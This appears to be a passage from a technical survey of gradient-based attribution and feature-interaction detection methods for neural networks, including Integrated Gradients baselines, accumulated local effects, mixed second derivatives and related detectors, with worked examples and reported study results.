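| Baseline | Output at baseline | Scores for x1, x2, x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (2, 3, 3) | 8 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0 | (2, 0, 6) | 8 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 4 | (0, 0, 4) | 4 |

The baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) have the same output and both sets of scores satisfy completeness, so neither fact helps us choose between them. Using (0, 2, 0) means asking why the output is 8 instead of 0 given that x2 is 2, so all the credit for the product goes to x3. Sarpong and Commey conclude from a similar example that both answers are valid for their own question. That is a fair defence of the method, but it means that scores are hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

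Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and whose output is near zero. A near-zero output is not enough, since someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that the classifier gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, the attributions might reflect its oddities. They suggest a black image for object recognition, although an image of random noise also contains no objects.

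A feature that equals its baseline always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. Black pixels therefore score zero with a black baseline, as they do with gradient times input.

One reply is that a feature at its baseline value is absent and should get no credit. Sarpong and Commey list this as an axiom called missingness. It makes sense when a value of zero means that a word or chemical group does not occur, but less so for pixels, because black is as much a colour as white. The usual remedy for pixels is to use more than one baseline.

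### Expected gradients

Expected gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data. Sarpong and Commey describe it under the name GradientSHAP and credit Erion and colleagues with working out its link to Shapley values. Its formula is

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x'_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α·(x − x'))]

where the average runs over random baselines x' and random fractions α between 0 and 1. A program can draw a new baseline and a new fraction for every gradient, so it doesn't have to compute a full integral for each baseline. Janizek and colleagues also average over baselines from the training set when no single baseline is suitable.

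Suppose the data for the running example are just (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 1). Averaging their rows in the table gives the scores (1, 1.5, 3.5). The feature x2 now gets some credit, although it has the same value in one of the baselines. The scores add up to 6, the output of 8 minus the average baseline output of 2. If the average data point, (0.5, 1, 0.5), were used as a single baseline instead, the scores would add up to 6.5, because the output there is 1.5.

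Averaging reduces the influence of any one baseline, but the user still has to choose a reference group. The user can compare a rejected loan application with all applications or only with successful ones, depending on what they want to explain. A feature still scores zero if its value in the input is the same as in every baseline.

### Unusual inputs along the path

The line between the baseline and the input can pass through inputs unlike any in the data. A dimmed photograph looks fairly natural, but no real molecule has atoms that are each 60% present, and the point halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure. The model never learned how to respond to such inputs, but its gradients at these points count as much as those near the real input.

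Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection to Shapley values, which mix features of the input with features of the baseline. The straight line avoids those mixtures but not the problem itself. Sarpong and Commey list methods that use other paths. Guided Integrated Gradients adapts the path to the model, Blur Integrated Gradients moves from a blurred image to a sharp one, and others use a generative model to choose the path. Each method has a drawback. For example, if the path depends on the model, two models and their sum may follow different paths, so the proof of linearity no longer applies.

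### A test on molecular models with known rules

It is usually hard to tell whether gradients along the path distort the scores, because nobody knows exactly what a trained network relies on. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 graph neural networks, which pass messages between bonded atoms, and set the weights by hand, so they knew which atoms each network used. Each network detects one chemical pattern, and none made a classification error when tested on millions of real molecules.

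They then measured how well attribution methods ranked atoms inside the pattern above those outside it. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the pattern scores higher than one from elsewhere in the molecule. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The baseline was a vector of zeros, which these networks treat as the absence of an atom.

The results depended on the networks' final step. In one version, the output is the strongest signal from any atom, and plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all had a mean AUROC of about 0.97. The other version combines the atoms' signals into an output that saturates at 1, so plain gradients and gradient times input fell to 0.5. Integrated Gradients reached 0.999 in this version and ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns, which is strong evidence that averaging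 along a path overcomes saturation.

The remaining errors came from the path. For one pattern, Integrated Gradients ranked some atoms wrongly in about 15% of molecules (173 of 1,137). Matuszek and colleagues traced one such error to a carbon outside the pattern, bonded to a nitrogen atom with four carbon neighbours. One unit in the network detects nitrogen atoms of this kind. At the fraction α along the path, every atom and bond has the strength α, and a message multiplies the strengths of the sender, the receiver and the bond. The unit therefore computes

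max(0, 4α³ − 3)

This is zero until α reaches about 0.91. Beyond that, strengthening any of the four carbons increases the unit's value, including the one outside the pattern. The increase passes through later layers and causes a burst in the output's gradient that starts at about α = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98. The real molecule contains the pattern with or without the carbon outside it, and the network classifies the molecule correctly either way. Yet that carbon scored higher than two atoms in the pattern.

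The Integrated Gradients score follows correctly from the formula, because the output does respond to that carbon when every atom is at 98% strength. But the score is not evidence that the network needs the carbon to recognise the real molecule.

Matuszek and colleagues also rebuilt a network that detects a carbon bonded to one hydrogen and double-bonded to an oxygen. They added layers that pass redundant messages between neighbouring atoms without changing the classification of real molecules. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules for the original network, but in only 7.6% of them for the rebuilt one, although the mean AUROC was still 0.97. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, and these two can differ on the partial molecules along the path.

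The networks are artificial, and Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often trained networks cause such errors. They built one more network, from a standard type of layer, to detect molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. On this network, Integrated Gradients had a mean AUROC of only 0.71 and did not produce a perfect ranking for any of the 9,999 test molecules. It gave no credit to the oxygen because this network represents oxygen by zeros, the same as the baseline. A different baseline might correct that, but Integrated Gradients also failed to credit the atom next to the fluorine, which often has a nonzero representation. The network uses that atom only to receive the fluorine's message, so changing the atom's own features hardly affects the output.

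## What first-order gradients show about interactions

The functions x1 + x2 and x1·x2 both have the gradient (1, 1) at the input (1, 1). The features interact only in the second function, so a single gradient vector cannot show whether features interact. Knowing the output as well doesn't help, because x1·x2 + 1 matches x1 + x2 in both output and gradient at that point. Similarly, the running example has output 8 and gradient (2, 3, 2) at (1, 2, 3), as does the additive function 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 2·x3 − 6.

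Gradients at different inputs can reveal an interaction. In the running example, changing x3 from 3 to 0 changes the gradient from (2, 3, 2) to (2, 0, 2). Only x3 changed, and the slope for x2 changed with it, so the slope for x2 must depend on x3. Equal slopes at two inputs don't rule out an interaction, however. In x1·x2², the slope for x1 depends on x2 but is 1 at both x2 = −1 and x2 = 1.

### How attributions hide interactions

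In the running example, the gradient times input scores exceed the output by 6 because the product x2·x3 counts twice. Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions gives the general rule. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by t multiplies its output by t^k. For such a function, the scores add up to k times the output:

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = k · f(x)

This follows from differentiating both sides of f(t·x) = t^k · f(x) with respect to t and setting t to 1. A product of k different features has degree k, so its gradient times input attributions sum to k times its value. In the running example, 2·x1 has degree 1 and x2·x3 has degree 2, so the attributions sum to 2 + 2·6 = 14. For the product x1·x2·x3 at the same input, each feature gets the full 6, and the total is 18.

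The excess is not a reliable sign of interaction, though. The function x1² has only one feature, but because it has degree 2, its score at x1 = 3 is 18, twice its output of 9. The features of max(0, x1 − x2) do interact, but the function has degree 1, so its scores at (3, 1), which are 3 and −1, add up to its output of 2.

Integrated Gradients removes the excess but does not reveal the interaction. With a baseline of zeros, its scores are (2, 3, 3), the same as for the additive function 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 + x3. A user who interpreted x2's score of 3 as a separate effect would expect the output to fall from 8 to 5 when x2 is set to 0, but it falls to 2.

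### Slopes that vary across the data

A simple way to look for interactions is to compute the gradient at many data points and measure how much each feature's slope varies. A slope can vary because the feature interacts with others or because the model's output is curved in that feature. For example, x1² has no interactions, but its slope is 2·x1, which is 2 at x1 = 1 and 6 at x1 = 3.

The remedy is to compare a feature's slopes at inputs where that feature has the same value. If x1 does not interact with the other features, the model is a function g(x1) plus a function of the rest, and the slope for x1 is g'(x1) whatever values the other features take. So any difference between slopes at the same x1 comes from an interaction.

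*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) presents plots based on this principle. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot has one curve for each data point, showing how the prediction changes as one feature moves through its observed range while the others stay fixed. A derivative ICE plot shows the slopes of these curves. If the feature does not interact with any other, all the slope curves coincide. In the running example, the slope curves for x1 all lie at 2, while those for x2 are horizontal lines at different heights, one for each value of x3 in the data.

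Goldstein and colleagues also plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the feature. To check whether curvature alone could look like an interaction, they simulated 1,000 points from X1² + X2 plus noise and fitted a model that could include an interaction. The ICE curves for X1 were parallel parabolas, and the slope curves differed little from one another.

In another simulation, the outcome was 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 plus noise, with an additional 10·X2 whenever X3 was at least 0. The slope for X2 is thus −5 when X3 is negative and +5 otherwise. The individual prediction curves clearly rose or fell as X2 changed, but their average was almost flat, which on its own would suggest that X2 has no effect. The slopes for X3 varied only where X3 was between about −0.025 and 0.025, the range in which the fitted model switched from one pattern to the other.

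They then applied the plots to a small neural network that predicted tasters' ratings of 5,000 white wines from 11 chemical measurements. On average, the predicted rating rose with pH. But the slopes were mostly positive for wines high in alcohol and mostly negative for the rest, and they differed most at low pH.

This interaction may not exist in the wines. To test whether it does, Goldstein and colleagues hid the real plot among 19 others from networks trained on artificial data without the interaction. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the result is significant at the 5% level. The wine plot was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones, so they considered the evidence modest. In a trial comparing cognitive therapy with an antidepressant, the real plot stood out clearly.

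### Averaging slopes over realistic inputs

Moving one feature while keeping the others fixed can create inputs that never occur. In the wine example, some low-alcohol curves turned upwards at high pH, where the data contained no low-alcohol wines.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects to avoid this. For each value z of a feature, the method averages the slope only over inputs that plausibly occur with that value. It then adds up these averages from the bottom of the feature's range:

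ALE_1(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the feature's lowest value to x, and the constant centres the curve on zero. To estimate the integral, the analyst divides the feature's range into intervals. For each data point in an interval, the local effect is the model's output at the interval's upper end minus its output at the lower end. The analyst averages these effects within each interval and adds up the averages.

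Apley tested the method on neural networks trained on 50 simulated data sets in which two features were almost equal and the outcome was X1 + X2² plus noise. The accumulated curves were close to the true line and parabola every time. Partial dependence plots, which average the ICE curves, were often too inaccurate to be useful. The method needs only two model runs per data point, while a partial dependence plot with 50 positions needs 50.

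Researchers still use this approach. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) divides each continuous feature into 20 intervals to plot its effect in a survival model, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses the approach to measure overall feature importance.

Averaging can still hide an interaction. Suppose the model is x1·x2 and both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. The slope for x1 is x2, whose average at x1 = z is ρ·z. Accumulating this average gives the curve ρ·(x1² − 1)/2. (Apley's text omits the division by 2.) The curve is flat if the features are independent, even though the model consists entirely of an interaction, and if they are correlated, the interaction looks like curvature in x1. Apley warns against interpreting such a curve by itself and defines a separate plot for pairs of features, based on mixed derivatives or the corresponding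 differences.

*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) reports the standard deviation of the slopes alongside their average. It computes the slopes from the model's gradient at the data points, so it doesn't create any artificial inputs. At a fixed value of the feature, the standard deviation is zero if the feature doesn't interact with the others. In practice, few data points share exactly the same value, so the analyst has to pool those in an interval, where curvature can also make the slopes vary. *RHALE* proves that the variance of the pooled slopes is the sum of the average variance at fixed values, which comes from interactions, and the variation of the average slope across the interval.

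One of their test functions, 4·x1² + x2² + x1·x2, shows how large the second part can be. The slope for x1 is 8·x1 + x2. In their simulation, x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x2 equals x1 plus noise with a variance of 0.5. At any fixed x1, the standard deviation of the slope is 0.71, all of it due to x2. Pooling the whole range raises it to 2.69, because the average slope increases from 0 to 9. Splitting the range into ten intervals reduces it to 0.75, but each interval contains fewer points, so the estimates are noisier. Their method chooses the widths automatically, with wide intervals where the average slope is nearly constant and narrow ones where it changes quickly. On this function, the method came close to the best achievable accuracy.

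A feature's gradients can still miss an interaction if the feature affects the output only through a jump. Gkolemis and colleagues applied their method to the simulation in which X3 determines whether the slope for X2 is −5 or +5. They found that the slope for X3 was always zero and concluded that X3 is unrelated to the output. But when X2 is 1, moving X3 from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the output by 10. The function is flat in X3 on both sides of the jump, so users can't detect the jump from gradients with respect to X3. The interaction is visible only in the slopes for X2, so users should be cautious about declaring a feature irrelevant because its own slope is always zero.

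The standard deviation also doesn't identify which other feature changes the slope. One way to find out is to change the other features one at a time.

### Changing one feature and measuring another's attribution

Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, took this approach in a method called Deep Feature Interaction Maps. They wanted to know which parts of a DNA sequence work together when proteins bind to it. The method has four steps:

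1. Compute an attribution for every position in the sequence, using gradient times input or DeepLIFT.
2. Change the letter at one position, the source.
3. Compute all the attributions again.
4. Subtract the new attributions from the original ones. The difference at any other position, the target, is its interaction score with the source.

In the running example, changing x3 from 3 to 0 changes the gradient times input scores from (2, 6, 6) to (2, 0, 0). The score for x2 falls by 6 and the score for x1 does not change, which correctly identifies x2 as the partner of x3. Since x2 keeps its value, its own curvature cannot cause the drop in its score. But the size of the interaction score depends on the attribution method. With Integrated Gradients and a baseline of zeros, the score for x2 would fall by only 3.

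Each change to a source requires one more backward pass, which gives the scores for all targets at once. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, whereas testing every pair of changes separately would make it grow with the square of the length. To measure the interaction between two motifs (short patterns that proteins recognise), Greenside and colleagues replace the whole source motif with average letter frequencies and add up the resulting changes in score across the target motif.

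The interaction score can depend on which feature is set to 0. For x1·x2² at (1, 1), gradient times input gives x1 an attribution of 1 and x2 an attribution of 2. Setting x2 to 0 lowers the attribution for x1 by 1, but setting x1 to 0 lowers the attribution for x2 by 2. The two features have only one joint effect, so the interaction scores measure how strongly an attribution responds to a change rather than the size of the interaction.

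Greenside and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 simulated sequences. They trained a network to recognise sequences that contained motifs for two proteins, ELF1 and SIX5, and added two other motifs at random as decoys. The network made no errors on the validation data. Only the pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 motifs had high interaction scores, with both DeepLIFT and gradient times input. But this was an easy test because the labels depended on a single pair of motifs.

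They also trained a network to predict where proteins bind in human blood cells. Motifs for GATA1 and TAL1, which are known to bind together, had higher interaction scores when they were within 20 DNA letters of each other than when further apart. Some strong interactions extended to about 70 letters. An independent study of genetic variants had found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding up to 75 letters away, which supports the result.

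The method is hard to apply outside genomics because, as Janizek and colleagues point out, it works only when features have a few discrete values. A DNA letter can change in only three ways, but a continuous feature can change by any amount, and different amounts can give different scores. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, add that the method is slow and that nobody had tested it on realistic simulations. They built harder data sets with 40 to 80 interacting pairs of motifs to evaluate an alternative that infers interactions from a network's attention weights. Earlier work had found that this alternative gave comparable results with much less computation.

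### Separating curvature from interaction

Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, deal with the confusion between curvature and interaction by measuring both. They put the features on a common scale, compute first and second derivatives at many data points, and summarise each feature with four numbers:

- *Impact* is the average absolute slope.
- *Volatility* is the variance of the slope.
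- *Non-linearity* is the average absolute second derivative with respect to the feature itself.
- *Interaction* is the average absolute mixed derivative with each other feature, added up over those features.

Volatility alone can't distinguish non-linearity from interaction, because either can make it positive. For x1², non-linearity is 2 and interaction is 0, and volatility is positive if x1 varies in the data. For x2 in the running example, non-linearity is 0 and interaction is 1, and volatility is positive if x3 varies.

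The difference matters in practice, as their analysis of a network trained on simulated loan data shows:

| Feature | Impact | Volatility | Non-linearity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 3.37 | 4.07 | 6.94 | 0.32 |
| Risk of loan purpose | 4.21 | 2.45 | 0.66 | 6.90 |
| Number of recent inquiries | 2.19 | 2.19 | 0.56 | 5.34 |
| Employment stability | 1.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

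An analyst who ranked features by slope variance to find interactions would start with the debt-to-income ratio, which has the most variable slope but the lowest interaction score. Employment stability has the least variable slope, but its interaction score is six times as high.

Najafi and colleagues used this analysis to improve a linear model of the same data. With the original features, the model explained less than 1% of the variance (an R² of 0.0093). Adding the square of the debt-to-income ratio and the product of loan-purpose risk and recent inquiries raised the R² to 0.697. This suggests that the analysis identified useful terms, but they added both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the interaction contributed. They also compared the new model only with the original, not with a model that included every square and product.

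A second experiment tested whether ordinary attributions can make an interaction look like a feature's separate effect. The outcome depended strongly on the product of credit history length and recent inquiries, while each had a negligible effect of its own. SHAP, a widely used method that estimates Shapley values, gave credit history a score of 7.56, higher than the 6.69 it gave to loan purpose, which had a real linear effect. When Najafi and colleagues trained a new network on data generated without recent inquiries or the product, the SHAP score for credit history fell to 0.44.

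The interaction scores distinguished credit history (2.45) from loan purpose (0.19) in the first network. They also showed that credit history and recent inquiries were about equally involved (2.45 and 2.52), whereas SHAP gave them 7.56 and 1.89. The impact score had the same weakness as SHAP, falling from 7.01 to 0.31 when the partner was absent.

Najafi and colleagues also applied the method to a hand-written function with known derivatives, and it produced the expected profile for each of eight features. This confirms that the calculation works, but it provides little evidence about trained networks. One of these features was multiplied by a random context variable, which illustrates that slopes can also vary because of an influence that isn't among the features being analysed.

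In another simulation, they computed the scores throughout training. A large network reached an R² of 0.99, and the only strong interaction was between the two features designed to interact. Their interaction scores stayed near zero for about 60 passes through the data before rising sharply. A smaller network reached an R² of only 0.25 and showed no clear pattern.

The evidence from real data is weaker because the true interactions are unknown. On California house prices, Gkolemis and colleagues found that the slope for latitude varied widely among houses. Najafi and colleagues analysed a different network trained on the same data, and their mixed derivatives linked latitude to longitude and to income. These links are plausible, since prices depend on location, but they had no independent way to check them.

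Identifying these partners requires the mixed derivative for every pair of features, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of features. Najafi and colleagues consider this feasible for hundreds of features. For larger inputs, they suggest analysing only a selected subset, which could exclude the partner of a feature that seems unimportant by itself.

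## Detecting interactions with mixed second derivatives

For a smooth function, the mixed partial derivative with respect to two features is zero everywhere if and only if the features do not interact, so it gives an exact test for interactions. The test is harder to apply to a trained network because there are many pairs of features to check and the network's second derivatives can be inaccurate.

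### Why a zero mixed derivative rules out an interaction

Suppose f has continuous second derivatives and is defined on a box, meaning each feature has a range and every combination of values within those ranges is a valid input. Features i and j do not interact if f = g + h, where g does not depend on x_i and h does not depend on x_j.

If f has this form, its mixed derivative is zero. Differentiating with respect to x_i removes g and leaves the slope of h. That slope does not contain x_j, so differentiating it with respect to x_j gives 0.

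The converse uses the four-point difference. Hold all other features fixed, move x_i from a to a' and x_j from b to b', and write only these two values as arguments:

D = f(a', b') − f(a', b) − f(a, b') + f(a, b)

1. At any value of x_i, the slope for x_i when x_j = b', minus the slope when x_j = b, is the integral of the mixed derivative over x_j from b to b'.
2. Integrating this difference over x_i from a to a' turns the two slopes into changes in output, [f(a', b') − f(a, b')] − [f(a', b) − f(a, b)], which is D.
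3. D is therefore the double integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle between the four points.
4. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, D is zero for every rectangle. Keeping a and b fixed and letting a' and b' be any values of x_i and x_j gives f(x_i, x_j) = f(a, x_j) + f(x_i, b) − f(a, b). The first term leaves out x_i and the other two leave out x_j, so the features do not interact.

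In the running example, moving x2 from 0 to 2 and x3 from 0 to 3 gives D = 8 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 6. The mixed derivative is 1 and the rectangle has an area of 2·3 = 6, so the double integral is also 6.

The proof fails for functions that jump. If the output is 1 when both features exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the mixed derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, but the four-point difference from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 1. ReLU networks have a similar problem, since their second derivatives are zero within each linear region.

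The same argument applies to larger groups of features. A smooth function has no three-way interaction exactly when its third mixed derivative is zero everywhere. The corresponding finite difference uses the function's values at the eight corners of a box.

### Global and local criteria

Nobody can check a derivative at every input, so *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* averages over the data. Two features interact if

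E[(∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j)²] > 0

Squaring the mixed derivative before averaging stops positive and negative values from cancelling. For example, the mixed derivative of x1²·x2 is 2·x1. If x1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, this derivative averages 0 even though the features interact, but its square averages 4/3.

*Feature Interaction Interpretability* (Tsang, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) explains one prediction by using the squared derivative at a single input, without averaging. Its method, GradientNID, differentiates a small network trained to reproduce the original model's outputs. To get training data, the method switches random groups of features "off", for example by replacing part of an image with its average colour, and records the original model's output each time. The small network is trained on 5,000 of these altered inputs. It uses softplus units, log(1 + exp(z)), which are a smooth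 approximation of ReLU units.

This makes the method usable with any model, including decision trees, but the altered inputs represent each feature only as on (1) or off (0). The model's outputs at these inputs determine the four-point difference between on and off, but not the mixed derivative where every feature is on. For example, x1·x2 and x1²·x2² agree for every combination of zeros and ones, yet their mixed derivatives at (1, 1) are 1 and 4. The score therefore depends partly on how the small network interpolates between 0 and 1.

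Tsang and colleagues tested GradientNID on simulated functions with continuous features, where they sampled inputs around each point instead of switching features off. In most cases the method had to rank one true pair above all others. For the function 10·x1·x2 plus eight separate linear terms, it did so for at least 96% of inputs on each of three types of model. When the coefficient of x1·x2 was reduced from 10 to 1, it succeeded for 95% of inputs on two types of neural network, but for only 60% on a tree model. Tree-SHAP, a method designed for trees, was right every time.

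### Computing second derivatives

Backpropagation is a series of differentiable operations, so a program can record them and differentiate again. This is called double backpropagation. In the running example, the first backward pass gives x3 as the slope for x2. Differentiating x3 with respect to all three features gives (0, 0, 1), which is the row for x2 in the input Hessian.

A Hessian-vector product generalises this. The user picks a fixed vector v, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of v, and adds up the results. The sum is a single number, so one more backward pass differentiates it with respect to every feature:

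∇(v · ∇f) = H·v

Here H is the input Hessian. If v has a 1 for one feature and zeros elsewhere, Hv is that feature's row of H. If v has a 1 for every pixel in a region and zeros elsewhere, Hv is the sum of those pixels' rows, which shows how each pixel's slope changes when the whole region brightens.

Each Hessian-vector product takes a few times as long to compute as a gradient, regardless of the number of features, so finding the features that interact with one chosen feature is fast. Computing the full Hessian takes one product per feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,528 products, and the resulting matrix has about 22.7 billion entries, or roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes each.

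Interactions among larger groups are even harder to find because there are more groups to check. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 groups of four. In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020) check fewer groups by relying on the fact that a group can interact only if all its smaller subgroups do. Their method, T-NID, scores every pair, keeps the ten strongest, and builds triples only from those. It then repeats this for groups of up to five features.

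The shortcut is valid for the function as a whole, but T-NID estimates each interaction from only four representative inputs. A mixed derivative can be zero at one input even though the features interact elsewhere. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 0), the mixed derivative for x1 and x2 is 0, while the third derivative is 1. If x3 were 0 at all four inputs, the search would drop the pair and never test the triple.

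### Balancing noise against cancellation

A trained network's mixed derivative is almost never exactly zero, even for features that don't interact. Squaring these small errors or taking their absolute values makes every score positive, so every pair seems to interact a little. A signed average lets random errors cancel, but real interactions can cancel too, as in the x1²·x2 example.

As a compromise, Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, sort the data into groups of similar inputs and take the signed average of the mixed derivative within each group. They then average the absolute values of those averages, giving larger groups more weight. For x1²·x2, one group gives a score of 0. Two groups, one with negative x1 and one with positive x1, have averages of −1 and 1, so the score is 1. With one group per data point, the score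 becomes the plain average of absolute values, and the noise returns. Cui and colleagues choose the smallest number of groups beyond which the ranking of pairs hardly changes.

Cui and colleagues also wanted to know how certain each score is. They use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. They approximate this distribution with dropout, which switches off random units, and treat each choice of units as one draw from the distribution. They compute the score for many draws and call an interaction significant if the mean score is more than two standard deviations above zero. With K draws and D features, this takes on the order of K·D backward passes. A separate linear model handles the main effects, which might otherwise use up a small network's capacity.

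On simulated data with eight features and seven interacting pairs, the method with 11 groups ranked the true pairs clearly better than competing methods did. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) states that the method better controls false positives and false negatives in noisy data, but questions whether current training methods can make Bayesian networks accurate enough.

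### Limits on the variance an interaction explains

Engineers who study large simulations use derivatives to decide which inputs they can ignore. They often measure an input's importance by its total Sobol' index, the share of the output's variance that the input causes alone or through interactions. Estimating this index for every input takes many simulation runs. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) describes an upper bound on the index that uses the average squared derivative and takes less computation.

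Roustant, Fruth and colleagues extended the approach to pairs of features with crossed-derivative measures, in a 2014 paper that *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) cites. Applying the bound for single features twice gives a bound for a pair. If the features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance from all interactions that include both i and j is at most

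E[(∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j)²] / π⁴

For x1·x2, the bound is 1/97.4, or about 0.0103, and the true value is 1/144, or about 0.0069.

An analyst can therefore also use Friedman and Popescu's criterion to screen out pairs of features. If the average squared mixed derivative is small, the pair's interaction is guaranteed to explain little variance and can be discarded. A large average does not imply that the interaction explains much variance, because a tiny but rapid ripple in the output also has large derivatives. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) notes that derivative-based measures are useful for screening but do not divide up the variance.

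### Interactions between regions of an image

Single pixels are rarely the right units for explaining an image. Grad-CAM, a common explanation method, works instead with the feature vectors that a network computes for each region, and it estimates a region's importance by multiplying the vector's entries by their gradients. Lerman and colleagues extended it to pairs in a method called Taylor-CAM, which measures how the importance of one region changes when another region's vector changes. In the version they found to work at least as well as the alternative, the score is

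S_ij = Σ_p Σ_m x_ip · ∂²F/∂x_ip∂x_jm

where x_ip is entry p of region i's vector, x_jm is entry m of region j's, and F is the part of the network that follows. They then square the score, because a change of importance in either direction counts.

The score depends on the order of the regions. If we treat x2 and x3 in the running example as regions with one entry each, S_23 is 2·1 = 2 and S_32 is 3·1 = 3. Lerman and colleagues usually add the scores for the two directions, but argue that the difference between them can be informative. For example, the meaning of a yield sign depends on whether a car is coming, while the meaning of the car may not depend on the sign.

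They tested the method on a network that answers questions about coloured shapes, such as which shape is closest to the green square. For each of three kinds of question, they marked the relevant pair of objects in 20 images and checked whether the top-scoring pair matched:

| Question | Taylor-CAM | Tsang and colleagues' method | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest shape | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| Furthest shape | 55% | 35% | 50% |
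| Number with the same shape | 60% | 45% | 40% |

Each question had 20 images, and Taylor-CAM led Grad-CAM by one image on the furthest shape (11 against 10). Ten people also tried to guess the question from the highlighted regions alone. Taylor-CAM's users guessed "closest" correctly 76% of the time, compared with 44% for Grad-CAM's. This suggests the pairs were informative, though the study was very small.

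In another test, a network had to choose "stop" if a picture contained both a car and a red yield sign. Taylor-CAM sometimes linked one car to all the other cars and not to the sign. Lerman and colleagues worked out that each object had a different colour, so the network could infer that there was a red sign if no car was red.

The method can miss relationships that the network uses. Suppose the furthest and second-furthest circles are both blue. Moving the furthest one does not change the answer to "what colour is the furthest circle?", so the derivative may be small even though the network compared the distances.

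### Detectors that use no gradients

Friedman and Popescu measured interactions from averaged predictions, using the H-statistic. It compares partial dependence functions, which average the prediction over the data while one or two features stay fixed. After shifting each function to have a mean of zero, the statistic is

H²_jk = Σ (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / Σ F²_jk

The sums run over the data points. F_jk is the joint effect of the two features, and F_j and F_k are their separate effects. If the features do not interact, F_jk = F_j + F_k and H is zero.

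H² is a share of variance and the mixed derivative is a rate of change, so the two can rank feature pairs differently. The product x2·x3 always has a mixed derivative of 1, but its H² depends on the features' distribution. If the two features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, neither has an average effect alone, and H² is 1. If they run from 0 to 1 instead, most of the variance comes from their separate effects, and H² falls to 1/7.

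Dividing by the joint effect can also exaggerate trivial interactions. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), the H-statistic missed the interaction between x1 and x2, the only true one in a standard simulated data set. It gave the highest scores to two pairs of features that have no effect on the outcome, probably because such features have tiny joint effects in the fitted model, and random error can make most of a tiny effect look like interaction. Friedman and Popescu had pointed out that H does not measure how much an interaction matters to the model. To measure that, they suggested dividing by the variance of all predictions instead.

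Neural Interaction Detection (NID) finds interactions from a network's weights. Tsang and colleagues train a network with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, then look for features with large weights into the same unit of the first hidden layer. Because they search unit by unit, they can find large groups of interacting features without testing every combination. They applied NID to a model that predicts ad clicks, repeating the search for 1,000 users' records. The most frequent pair, found 525 times, was the device's internet address and the hour, which makes sense because the address reflects the user's time zone.

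They then added the interactions they found to other click models as extra features. On one large data set, this raised one model's AUROC from 0.8079 to 0.8097, while adding a similar number of parameters without the interactions raised it only to 0.8080. On a second data set, the improvements were smaller or absent.

Large weights into a shared unit do not prove an interaction. If x1 and x2 are never negative, the unit max(0, x1 + x2) is always active and just adds them. Cui and colleagues note that training a more accurate network does not guarantee more accurate NID results, because errors in the model and errors in the detection are hard to separate.

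Lerman and colleagues compared NID with derivatives on ten simulated functions. T-NID, which uses derivatives, had a mean AUROC of 0.975 for distinguishing interacting pairs from the rest, compared with 0.92 for NID, 0.892 for Tsang and colleagues' derivative method and 0.764 for Friedman and Popescu's. NID did better on some functions. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of derivatives, since T-NID and Tsang and colleagues' method both use them, yet their scores differ by more than those of T-NID and NID. For triples, T-NID scored 0.76 and NID 0.08, but Lerman and colleagues counted only true interactions that at least one of the two methods had found.

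The four-point difference is the most direct alternative. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (Li, Jaekel and Dellen, 2026) takes a test input and uses a random training input as the reference. It replaces feature i alone, feature j alone, and then both with the reference values, and averages the absolute four-point difference over up to 256 such pairs of inputs. The method works for any model, including ReLU networks and trees. Scoring all pairs of 100 features for one input and one reference takes 5,051 model runs, compared with 100 Hessian-vector products for the full matrix of second derivatives.

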